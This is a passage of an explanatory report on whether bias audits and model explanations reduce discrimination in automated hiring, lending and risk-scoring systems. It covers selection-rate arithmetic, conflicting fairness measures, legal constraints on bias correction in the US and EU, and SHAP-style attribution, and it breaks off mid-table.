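# Whether audits and explanations reduce discriminatory outcomes of automated decision systems

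## What are audits and explanations meant to do about discrimination?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or gives a score or recommendation to someone who does. Employers use them to screen applicants, lenders to approve loans, public agencies to choose whom to investigate, and hospitals to decide which patients get extra care. Many of these systems treat groups unequally, and proposed remedies usually call for audits, explanations or both. A bias audit measures how a system's decisions or errors differ between groups. An explanation is an account of why the system gave an output. Audits and explanations can change decisions only if someone acts on what they reveal, and the change has to reach the people whose applications, loans or care are at stake.

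### Where software enters a hiring decision

Some companies screen job applicants with software from pymetrics, a vendor of hiring tests. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the vendor's records of 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022 and described how each was processed. After applying, the applicant plays 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. A model converts how they play into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 produces the result "recommend", and a score below it produces "do not recommend". The software recommends 58.2% of a position's applicants on average. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so a recruiter is unlikely to look at applicants the software does not recommend.

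People make choices at every point around that score. The employer picks at least 50 of its current employees in the role, and pymetrics trains the model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. If most of those employees belong to one group, and that group tends to play differently, the model can learn the group's style of play along with whatever makes a good employee. Pymetrics also designs the games and sets the cut-off, and the recruiter decides how much weight to give the recommendation. A gap between groups in who is hired can start at any of these points, or earlier, in who applies.

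### What counts as discrimination

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment, which British and European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Software that deducted points for being a woman would be a clear example. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, arises, even without ill will, when a requirement that applies to everyone shuts out one group more than another and the employer cannot justify it.

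The idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a practice that excludes Black workers is unlawful if the employer cannot show that it is related to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, now requires the employer to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", as the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* in a later case set out. A measured difference between groups therefore does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the practice meets this standard.

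Deleting race or sex from the data may not stop a system from discriminating, because other inputs can carry the same information. Such an input is called a proxy. A postcode is the usual example, since people of different races often live in different places. Proxies are at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in which Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's applicant recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports the plaintiffs' argument that hiring software can treat medical leave as a sign of illness and screen people out for it. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software did so. Proxies can also be inputs that people would not recognise as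 such. Bommasani and colleagues found racial disparities in recommendations based only on game play. Many inputs that each reveal little about a person's group can together reveal a good deal about it.

The federal government has turned against the theory of disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they push employers towards racial preferences. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and name an equally effective alternative that would produce less inequality. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private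 and state-law claims. Another National Law Review article reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected the withdrawal of the guidelines' main provisions for November 2026, effective January 2027, though no final rule had been issued. If courts adopt the department's reading, evidence of what caused unequal selection rates will help a plaintiff more than a table of the rates.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

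Those guidelines are still the source of the arithmetic that most hiring audits use. It has two quantities:

selection rate = applicants selected from a group ÷ all applicants from that group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Auditing the Audits*. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

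The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, set out a threshold in its *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate in the example is exactly four-fifths, so selecting one fewer woman would put it below the threshold. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability. The EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", and the guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

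The exception for small numbers is there because luck alone produces gaps. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women advance, the impact ratio is 0.6, which looks dreadful, but two different decisions would have made the groups equal. A significance test asks how often chance would produce a gap of the observed size if both groups really had the same prospects. Bommasani and colleagues use a standard one, the two-sample z-test:

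z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined. If z is 1.96 or more, chance would produce a gap that large less than about one time in twenty. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, p̂ is 0.45 and z is 1.42. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in roughly 16% of such samples, so the figures are weak evidence of a real difference. With the same rates but a thousand applicants of each sex, z would be 4.5, and chance would be a poor explanation for the gap.

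Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 50% and 48%, z is 2.8, although the impact ratio is 0.96 and few people would call the gap serious. Bommasani and colleagues therefore use the term "adverse impact" only when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96, and the rest of this report does the same.

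### Fairness measures that conflict

The impact ratio compares how often groups get the favourable decision, regardless of whether the decisions were correct. Its ideal value is 1, which means that all groups are selected at the same rate (demographic parity). Two other families of measures depend on whether decisions were correct.

A system has equal error rates if it makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. For a score that predicts reoffending, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share rated high-risk among people who would not reoffend, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share rated low-risk among people who would. A system has equal predictive value if a high-risk rating is equally reliable for every group. The positive predictive value (PPV) measures this reliability as the share of people rated high-risk who go on to reoffend.

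Both demands sound reasonable, and in 2016 they collided over COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that its ratings had equal predictive value. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both were right, and that with these defendants it could hardly have been otherwise. Her proof rests on one equation, in which p is the base rate, the share of a group who actually reoffend:

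FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms. Of the people who will reoffend, a share of 1 − FNR get a high-risk rating. For each of these correct ratings, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Dividing the total number of false alarms by the number of people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates p, then p/(1 − p) differs between them, and so must their false positive rates.

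Two invented groups of 1,000 people make this concrete. The system has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 250 (25%) |
| Will reoffend, rated high-risk | 400 | 200 |
| Will not reoffend, rated high-risk | 100 | 50 |
| Positive predictive value | 400/500 = 80% | 200/250 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 50/250 = 20% |
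| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 50/750 = 6.7% |

A harmless person in group A is three times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a harmless person in group B. If the designers lower group A's false positive rate to 6.7% while keeping the positive predictive value at 0.8, its false negative rate must rise from 20% to 73%. Only equal base rates or a perfect predictor would remove this conflict. In the Florida data on COMPAS, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

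Choosing which measure to give up is a moral question, and scholars disagree about it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects to equal false positive rates because a designer can sometimes lower a group's rate by making predictions about that group worse, so that chance rather than risk determines whom a court detains. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the choice depends on how the system is used. There is a strong case for equal false positive rates when a false positive means jail for someone who would have done no harm. Missed cases may matter more when a positive result only triggers a second look, and a doctor who reads a clinical score needs the same number to mean the same risk in every patient. In the book's example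 of groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, a separate threshold for each can equalize their false positive rates at 26.9%, but a high-risk rating then no longer means the same thing in both groups.

A company can truthfully report that its system passed an audit on one measure even if it fails on another, so a "pass" means little until one knows which measure the auditor chose and why. In hiring, an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so it cannot fully calculate its error rates. This is one reason hiring audits rely so heavily on selection rates.

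### Transparency, explainability and accountability

Policy documents often don't distinguish between transparency, explainability and accountability, though a system can have any one of them without the others. Transparency means that people outside an organisation can learn that it uses a system, what the system is for, and how it performs. Explainability means that someone can find out, in terms they understand, why the system gave an output. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for the system's results and faces consequences if those results are bad.

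New York City's law on hiring software makes employers publish impact ratios but, as Gerchick and colleagues note, sets no ratio that they have to reach. The law therefore provides transparency but little accountability for the ratios themselves. Accountability also gets harder when several organisations share a decision, because an employer that blames its vendor and a vendor that blames its customers' settings may both be partly right. In the Workday case, the court had to consider how much of any disparate impact came from employers' preferences and how much came from Workday's own algorithms. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reported that the court found that evidence common to all the applicants could help to answer this.

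### Kinds of audit and explanation

Audits differ mainly in who carries them out. In an internal audit, the organisation that builds or uses the system examines it. In a commissioned audit, it pays an outside firm or researcher to do so. In an outside audit, researchers, journalists or campaigners examine the system without being hired by its owner. Pymetrics has had all three kinds. Its own researchers pooled all applications and compared selection rates. Academics it funded inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company had constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues then examined 1,746 positions one by one, under an agreement that did not let the company edit, restrict or veto the research.

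Internal auditors usually have the best data and the most direct access to the engineers, but also the strongest reasons to keep quiet. Outside auditors can publish what they like but may have no data, in which case they have to test the system from the outside. The classic method is to submit pairs of applications that differ only in a signal of race or sex. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter on such methods, describes the best-known example, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented CVs. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more interview invitations than identical CVs with Black-sounding names.

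The kind of discrimination an audit can find depends on its method. Paired testing comes close to a test for disparate treatment, since the paired applicants differ only in the cue to group membership. But it misses most of the effect of proxies such as neighbourhood and schooling, because researchers hold these constant. Comparing selection rates among real applicants captures the effect of proxies but mixes it with any real differences in qualifications.

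Explanations differ in what they describe. For example, a tool might score CVs and recommend anyone above 0.5, and an applicant might score 0.42 when the average is 0.55. A feature attribution gives how much each input contributed to the output. Relative to the average, an eight-month gap in employment might lower this applicant's score by 0.10, a typing test might lower it by 0.05, and long experience might raise it by 0.02. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. With a gap of one month, the applicant would have scored 0.51 and been recommended. A whole-model explanation describes the system's general behaviour, for example by listing its most influential inputs or giving a short set of rules that roughly reproduces its decisions.

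The rejected applicant may want the counterfactual, while a developer or regulator will learn more from the explanation of the whole model. None of these explanations mentions sex. To learn whether the employment gap works against women, we need to know how common long gaps are among women and men, and whether a gap predicts anything about the job. So an explanation can reveal discrimination only when combined with group data, and after an audit, people still need something like an explanation to know what to repair.

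### From a finding to a different decision

An audit or explanation can reduce discrimination only if someone detects a difference, finds its cause, decides to act, corrects the system, keeps the correction in place, and ensures that the final decisions change. The process can fail at any of these steps, and each requires its own kind of evidence.

Detecting discrimination requires data on outcomes by group, for enough people, in the job or programme where the decisions apply. The group data are often missing. In the pymetrics records, for example, only 40.2% of applicants had stated their race. To find the cause, an investigator needs to test plausible explanations. If the employment gap is the cause, removing it or reducing its weight should shrink the difference in outcomes. Good evidence that a company decided to act on a finding would be a dated record, such as a changed contract or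 a withdrawn product, with some sign that the finding prompted the change and that the company had not already planned it.

A correction, such as rebalanced training data or an altered threshold, needs to be tested on people whose data the engineers did not use to make it. The test should cover all groups, because a fix for one can harm another. It also needs to be repeated after the vendor retrains the model or a different population starts to apply, to check whether the correction has lasted. Showing that the correction changed outcomes requires data on who got the job, the loan or the treatment. The system's scores are not enough, because a recruiter can restore the old pattern by overriding the software's new recommendations.

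Much writing on the subject conflates three results: an audit found bias, someone acted on the finding, and fewer people were treated unequally. A study can establish beyond doubt that an audit found bias but contain no evidence on whether fewer people were treated unequally afterward.

Even a study that follows final decisions can mislead if it only compares outcomes before and after an audit. Suppose a company's impact ratio for women was 0.70 in the year before an audit and 0.82 in the year after. The audit may have caused the rise, but there are other possible explanations. The company may have had more vacancies and hired nearly every applicant, which pushes all selection rates up and the ratio towards 1. A recruitment drive may have brought in better-qualified women. Auditors also tend to pick systems with alarming figures, which are often partly due to chance, so the next figures are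 likely to be less extreme even if the audit has no effect.

A comparison group helps with all of this. If similar companies without an audit went from 0.71 to 0.80 over the same two years, then 0.09 of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, and at most 0.03 could be due to the audit. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the audit, and *Testing discrimination in practice* lists several ways it can go wrong. A new head of personnel might order the audit and rewrite the interview questions in the same month. Companies in the comparison group might read about the audit and fix their own software, which would make the audit look less useful than it was. Random year-to-year swings also tend to persist, so a run of good years can look like a lasting effect. A regulator could avoid much of this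 by randomly choosing which employers to audit first and using the others as the comparison group.

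## Does correcting bias fit with transparency, explanation and accountability?

An engineer who wants to narrow a gap between groups can change a model's training data, the quantity that training minimises, or the cut-off that turns the model's scores into decisions. Any of these corrections can bring an impact ratio up to 0.8. They differ in how much the employer must know about people's race or sex, what it can tell rejected applicants, and whether the correction is lawful, and the one that is easiest to explain is also the hardest to defend in an American court.

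### Three places to correct a model

Reweighting changes the data. A hiring model might learn from records of past employees whom managers labelled good or poor, and those labels may favour one group. The engineer weights the records so that group and label are unrelated:

weight for group g and label y = (share of people in g × share of people with label y) ÷ share of people with both

Suppose the records cover 100 men and 100 women, and managers labelled 50 of the men and 30 of the women as good. Overall, 40% of people have the good label. Each woman with that label gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ 0.15 = 1.33, and each man with it gets (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ 0.25 = 0.8. The 30 women now count as 40 people, and so do the 50 men. The weights undo some of the prejudice if the managers were prejudiced, but they remove real information if the labels were accurate. Either way, the weights don't guarantee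 equal selection rates, because new applicants may differ from the people in the records.

Weights also don't address causes outside the data. Pauline Kim's *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) gives the example of a workplace where harassment makes it harder for women to do their jobs well. Kim was responding to Kroll and colleagues, who had suggested hiring some low-scoring applicants at random to see whether the model had underrated them. She points out that women hired at random into such a workplace would also do worse, and their results might reinforce the bias.

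The engineer can instead change the training objective. Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that give the lowest prediction error. A fairness penalty adds a cost for the gap between groups:

minimise error(θ) + λ × |m₁(θ) − m₂(θ)|

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' average scores, and λ is a number that the engineer chooses. With λ at zero, nothing changes. A larger λ gives a smaller gap but usually more prediction errors. A constraint replaces the penalty with a fixed limit:

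minimise error(θ) subject to s₂(θ) ÷ s₁(θ) ≥ 0.8

where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates and group 1 has the higher one. Pymetrics used a constraint when it trained its hiring models.

The last option leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. An employer that buys its software may only be able to adjust the cut-off, since retraining requires access to the model. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) raise this problem in *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*. They also note that the common measures of bias compare two groups on a single characteristic. A correction that balances men against women, and separately Black against white applicants, may still leave Black women at a disadvantage.

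### Who gains, who loses and what they can be told

Suppose a model scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and recommends everyone who scores at least 0.50. Sixty people from A and 42 from B pass, so the impact ratio is 0.70. With a z-score of 2.5, this counts as adverse impact. Lowering the cut-off for B to 0.46 lets six more people from B pass and raises the ratio to 0.80. In theory, other changes to the cut-offs would do as well or better.

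| Cut-offs | Pass from A | Pass from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 for everyone | 60 | 42 | 0.70 |
| Lower for B | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
| Lower for B, higher for A | 56 | 46 | 0.82 |
| Higher for A | 52 | 42 | 0.81 |

When only B's cut-off changes, the six people from B who scored between 0.46 and 0.50 gain a recommendation. Nobody from A gets a worse result from the software, but everyone who had already passed faces more competition. If the recruiter interviews 51 of the recommended applicants at random, each one's chance falls from 50% to 47%. If the employer wants to keep the total at 102, four people from A lose their recommendation to four people from B. In the last row, eight people from A lose their recommendation and nobody gains one, yet the ratio is slightly better than in the second row. An auditor who sees only the ratio cannot tell these cases apart. Waller and colleagues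 warn that corrections made after scoring are easy to manipulate in this way. Raghavan and Kim raise a similar worry about developers who train models to pass a parity test in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*.

Separate cut-offs are easy to explain. An applicant from A who scored 0.47 could learn that the cut-off was 0.50 for A and 0.46 for B, so a member of B would have passed with the same score. This counterfactual explanation is complete and accurate, but it is also close to an admission of direct discrimination.

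If the employer corrects bias with a constraint in training, it cannot write such a sentence. When an applicant's group is not an input to the model, training can satisfy the constraint only by changing how the model uses inputs that differ between the groups. If members of B have more often worked part-time, for instance, the constrained model might deduct fewer points for part-time work. That would also help applicants from A who have worked part-time, but not applicants from B who have always worked full-time. A rejected applicant can get a feature attribution for the constrained model, but it will not show whether the constraint changed the decision. To find out, the employer would have to keep the unconstrained model and run the application through both.

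Waller and colleagues therefore count lost transparency among the drawbacks of correction, which adds another layer of automation to explain. The employer can restore some transparency by publishing the constraint, the selection rates before and after it, and the name of whoever approved it. Regulators and the public could then judge the policy, and someone would be accountable for it, but individual applicants would still not know why they were turned down.

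### Data on race, health and religion

All these corrections require data on who belongs to which group. Reweighting and constraints require it for the people in the training records, while separate cut-offs require it for every applicant at the moment of decision. Many employers have neither. Waller and colleagues report that organisations often avoid collecting such data because they believe, sometimes wrongly, that they are not allowed to use it to check their systems.

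The belief that privacy law hinders checks for bias has some basis in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so an employer can check for bias against women more easily than for bias against an ethnic minority.

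*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, widened the EU AI Act's exception for correcting bias. The old exception, in Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop software for uses such as hiring or credit scoring. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which also covers deployers, the organisations that use the software, and providers of other AI systems. According to the recitals, deployers' actions can cause bias too, and bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that score applications for public permits.

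Under Article 4a, an organisation may process special categories of data only when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and only if it meets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
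- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have sufficed.

For deployers, and for providers of systems that are not high-risk, the article is only a permission, and it states that they have no obligation to look for or correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have this obligation, but the Omnibus postponed the start of the part of the Act that imposes it. They can already use the data to prepare.

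Lawmakers disagreed over how widely to allow the use of sensitive data to correct bias. The European Commission's proposal, as the Council of the EU summarised it, would have let providers and deployers of all AI systems use the data "with the appropriate safeguards". In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked to keep the test of strict necessity, the National Law Review reported, and the final text applies it to everyone. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, still lists sensitive data among the areas where the new law "weakens or complicates safeguards".

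Two of the safeguards make independent checking harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could stop an employer from giving applicants' ethnic data to an outside auditor, or to the vendor that would have to retrain the model. And a company that must delete the data after a correction cannot use them to repeat the test a year later. Article 4a therefore suits a single in-house correction better than a series of independent audits. It governs only the use of data, and contains no exemption from the rules against treating people differently because of their ethnicity. British law has a similar gap between measuring bias and acting on it. Waller and colleagues note that the Equality Act makes it unlawful, except in special cases, to change an outcome on the basis of a protected characteristic.

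### The dispute over *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In the United States, Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the model in the example above counts as an employment test and the groups are racial, the lower cut-off for group B is unlawful whatever the employer's reasons.

Whether an employer may correct a test in other ways depends largely on how one reads the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, New Haven held promotion exams for its fire department. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. All ten candidates eligible for the eight vacancies were white. The city threw out the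 results because it feared a lawsuit over disparate impact, and firefighters who had done well sued.

The Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. It held that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. A large statistical gap was not enough without strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that the city had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. An audit that only compares selection rates does not provide either kind of evidence.

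Kroll and colleagues concluded in *Accountable Algorithms* that the ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano* might bar companies from correcting an algorithm after they discover that it discriminates, and that they should therefore design it to be fair from the start. Barocas and Selbst read the case similarly. Kim thinks this reading is mistaken. She argues that New Haven broke the law because it took something away from identifiable people who had spent months preparing for an exam on announced terms. In her view, someone who applies for a job next year has no comparable claim to the current version of a hiring model. She also notes that the majority opinion allows employers to consider fairness to all races when they design a test.

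Later decisions support her. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department*, a white officer had the top score on an old promotion exam, but the city replaced the exam and chose someone else. The appeals court found no disparate treatment, even if the city had partly wanted more racially balanced results. A white firefighter also lost his case in *Carroll v. City of Mount Vernon*, where he missed his chance of promotion when a list expired while the city's lawyers reviewed complaints from minority firefighters.

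Both cities, however, replaced one exam with another that was the same for everybody. Buffalo also had a reason unrelated to race, because an expert had found that the old exam relied on a job analysis 30 years out of date. The decisions are good authority for removing a faulty input from a model, but weaker authority for training a model until Black and white applicants pass at a chosen ratio, because race then enters the calculation. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (Bent, 2020) examines whether such a correction is an adverse action "because of" a protected characteristic, which *Ricci* does not settle.

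The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 makes corrections riskier. According to Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), the department would impose liability for a disparity only when it gives rise to a strong inference of intentional discrimination. If courts agreed, employers would rarely face liability for disparate impact, and so could rarely use the exception in *Ricci*, which depends on the threat of that liability. The opinion does not bind courts, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises employers to review any policy that uses race or sex in employment decisions. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Some will conclude that it is safer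 not to test, because testing without acting on the results produces evidence for rejected minority applicants, and correcting the model may produce evidence for other applicants.

The law therefore steers employers away from separate cut-offs and towards changes in the model, whose effect on any one person is harder to see. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues argue instead that a planner who builds her own algorithm should train it the same way whether or not she cares about equity, since even biased data contain useful information. Her concern for equity should affect only how she uses the predictions. In hiring, that means setting separate cut-offs, which Title VII prohibits.

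### What a simple model leaves out

Another way to reconcile fairness with explanation would be to use a model simple enough for anyone to follow. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved that, under certain assumptions, this harms disadvantaged groups. They assume that each applicant has a true value, which depends on the applicant's characteristics and not on group membership. They also assume that the ratio of applicants from an advantaged group, A, to applicants from a disadvantaged group, D, rises with that value. A simple rule ignores some characteristics, pools applicants who match on the rest, and assigns each of them the pool's average value. They measure equity by the share of places that go to D.

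The paper shows that for every simple rule, there is a more complex one that does at least as well on both average value and equity at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. It also shows that when a simple rule ignores group membership, a decision-maker who cares only about quality has a reason to start using group membership, to the detriment of group D.

The paper's illustration is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Some invented numbers show how this works.

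| Applicants | True value | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| High grades, strong essay | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| High grades, weak essay | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Low grades, strong essay | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| Low grades, weak essay | 20 | 20 | 35 |

The college has 60 places. It could fill them in at least four ways, with these results on average:

| Rule | From A | From D | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
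| Draw at random from those with high grades | 36 | 24 | 78 |
| Admit those with high grades from A first | 60 | 0 | 80 |
| Admit those from D with high grades and strong essays, then draw from the others with high grades | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Read all essays and ignore group | 40 | 20 | 90 |

The first rule is the simple one. Among applicants with high grades, those from A have an average value of 80 and those from D only 75, because fewer of those from D wrote strong essays. A college that wants the best students but no longer reads essays can therefore do better by favouring A, as in the second row. If it read the essays, it would gain nothing by considering group membership.

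The third row shows the kind of improvement that the proof guarantees, with more students from D and a higher average. But it puts applicants from D ahead of applicants from A with the same grades and equally good essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow this in their model partly because colleges may lawfully favour some groups, such as people from poorer areas. For race in American hiring, the improvement would raise a problem under Title VII. The fourth row complies with the equal-treatment rule and selects by far the best students, but D gets 20 places instead of 24. The paper's own worked example has the same feature. A complex model that ignores group can therefore be less equal than a simple one. The theorem shows that a fairer complex rule exists, but does not settle whether an employer could lawfully use it.

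The results also depend on the assumption about disadvantage, which requires more than A having the higher average. In one of the paper's examples, A's average is 0.182 and D's is 0.174, but D has more of the very best applicants, and the simple rule cannot be improved on both counts. The results also do not cover models that add up points for each characteristic, a common form for credit scorecards. Whether something similar holds for them is an open question.

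A real case resembles Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second result. Some American localities barred employers from asking applicants about criminal records, and a field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks then grew. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the records used race to guess at them.

### Readable models and testable models

The argument for interpretable models starts with the need to find bias. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that such models are easier to examine and audit, and that building one may involve more people. Garrett and Rudin, in *The Right to a Glass Box*, argue that in criminal justice, models that even experts cannot fully understand endanger public safety and constitutional rights.

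This argument is strongest where the training data are least reliable. The proof compares a simple rule with the best decisions someone could make if they knew every applicant's true value, but an employer has only its managers' ratings. If those ratings are prejudiced, a model with 500 inputs may reproduce the prejudice in finer detail, whereas an outsider can at least object to one of the inputs on a list of six. Where the outcome is well measured, as with loan repayment, a longer list of inputs may let strong applicants from a disadvantaged group show strengths that a short list ignores.

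Other researchers argue that people can catch a model discriminating without understanding it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, argued that discrimination is easier to prove when software makes the decision than when a person does, because the software's designers have to specify what it predicts and from which data. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2020) repeated the argument in a shorter paper, and said the law would have to change to make the evidence available.

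Yunsieg Kim and Eisler, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, explain what this could mean in court. Title VII requires a plaintiff to identify the particular practice that caused a disparity. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, women with some 1.5 million claims could not sue together because thousands of managers had made decisions in different ways. But in the Workday case, the court called the company's recommendation system a "unified policy". Plaintiffs can rerun a model with one input changed, which they cannot do with a manager's decision. They can also remove an input, measure how much the disparity shrinks, and propose the revised model as a less discriminatory alternative.

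All of this depends on access to the model and the applicant data, which companies rarely give plaintiffs. As Kim and Eisler concede, plaintiffs "cannot challenge what they cannot see". Kim and Eisler may also overstate the contrast with human judgement. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a single method that flags decisions by people or software when they favour one group over similarly qualified members of another. Still, only software can be rerun under controlled conditions, and this can be done without knowing how it works inside. Deciding what to fix, however, requires knowing which inputs produce the gap between groups, and for a complex model only an explanation tool can show that.

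## Can explanation methods find what makes a model discriminate?

SHAP and LIME, two popular tools for feature attribution, change a model's inputs and record how its output changes. Both explain one person's score at a time. Explaining a gap between groups takes a further step, and an engineer who knows which inputs produce the gap may still not know how to close it.

### How attribution divides a score

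SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. Imagine revealing the applicant's inputs one at a time and noting how far each one moves the expected score. The size of each move can depend on the order, so an input's Shapley value is its average move over all possible orders. For input i in a set N of n inputs:

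φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among all applicants. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose a lender's model gives 3 points to applicants who have both a long credit history and no missed payments, and 0 to everyone else. Half of applicants have a long history, two-thirds have missed no payments, and the two are unrelated, so the average score is 1. An applicant who has both scores 3, which is 2 points above the average, and Shapley values divide those 2 points between the history and the payment record. Revealing the history first raises the expected score from 1 to 2, and the payment record then raises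 it to 3. In the other order, the payment record raises it from 1 to 1.5, and the history raises it to 3. The history's Shapley value is the average of its two increases, 1 and 1.5, which is 1.25. The payment record's is 0.75. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the person's score and the average.

A model with hundreds of inputs has too many orders to try, so software estimates the values. LIME instead creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, fits a simple linear formula to the results, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

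### A proxy that one person's explanation misses

Suppose another credit model gives 2 points for living in a certain postcode and 4 points for having missed no payments. Race is not an input. Groups A and B are the same size, and 75% of each have missed no payments, but 60% of A and only 20% of B live in the postcode. Postcode points average 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so the groups' average scores differ by 0.8.

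An applicant from B who lives elsewhere and has missed payments scores 0, against an average of 3.8. The attribution is −3 for the payment record and −0.8 for the postcode. Race gets no attribution because it is not an input. If it were an input that the model ignored, its Shapley value would be zero, because revealing it would never change the score. A reader would correctly conclude that missed payments were the main problem and that the model did not use race, but neither conclusion explains why members of B get lower scores on average.

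To explain that, an analyst has to attribute the gap between the groups instead of one person's score:

part of the gap due to input i = average φᵢ in group A − average φᵢ in group B

People who live in the postcode get +1.2 for it, and everyone else gets −0.8. Averaging these values within each group gives the following result:

| Input | Applicant from B | Average for A | Average for B | Part of the gap |
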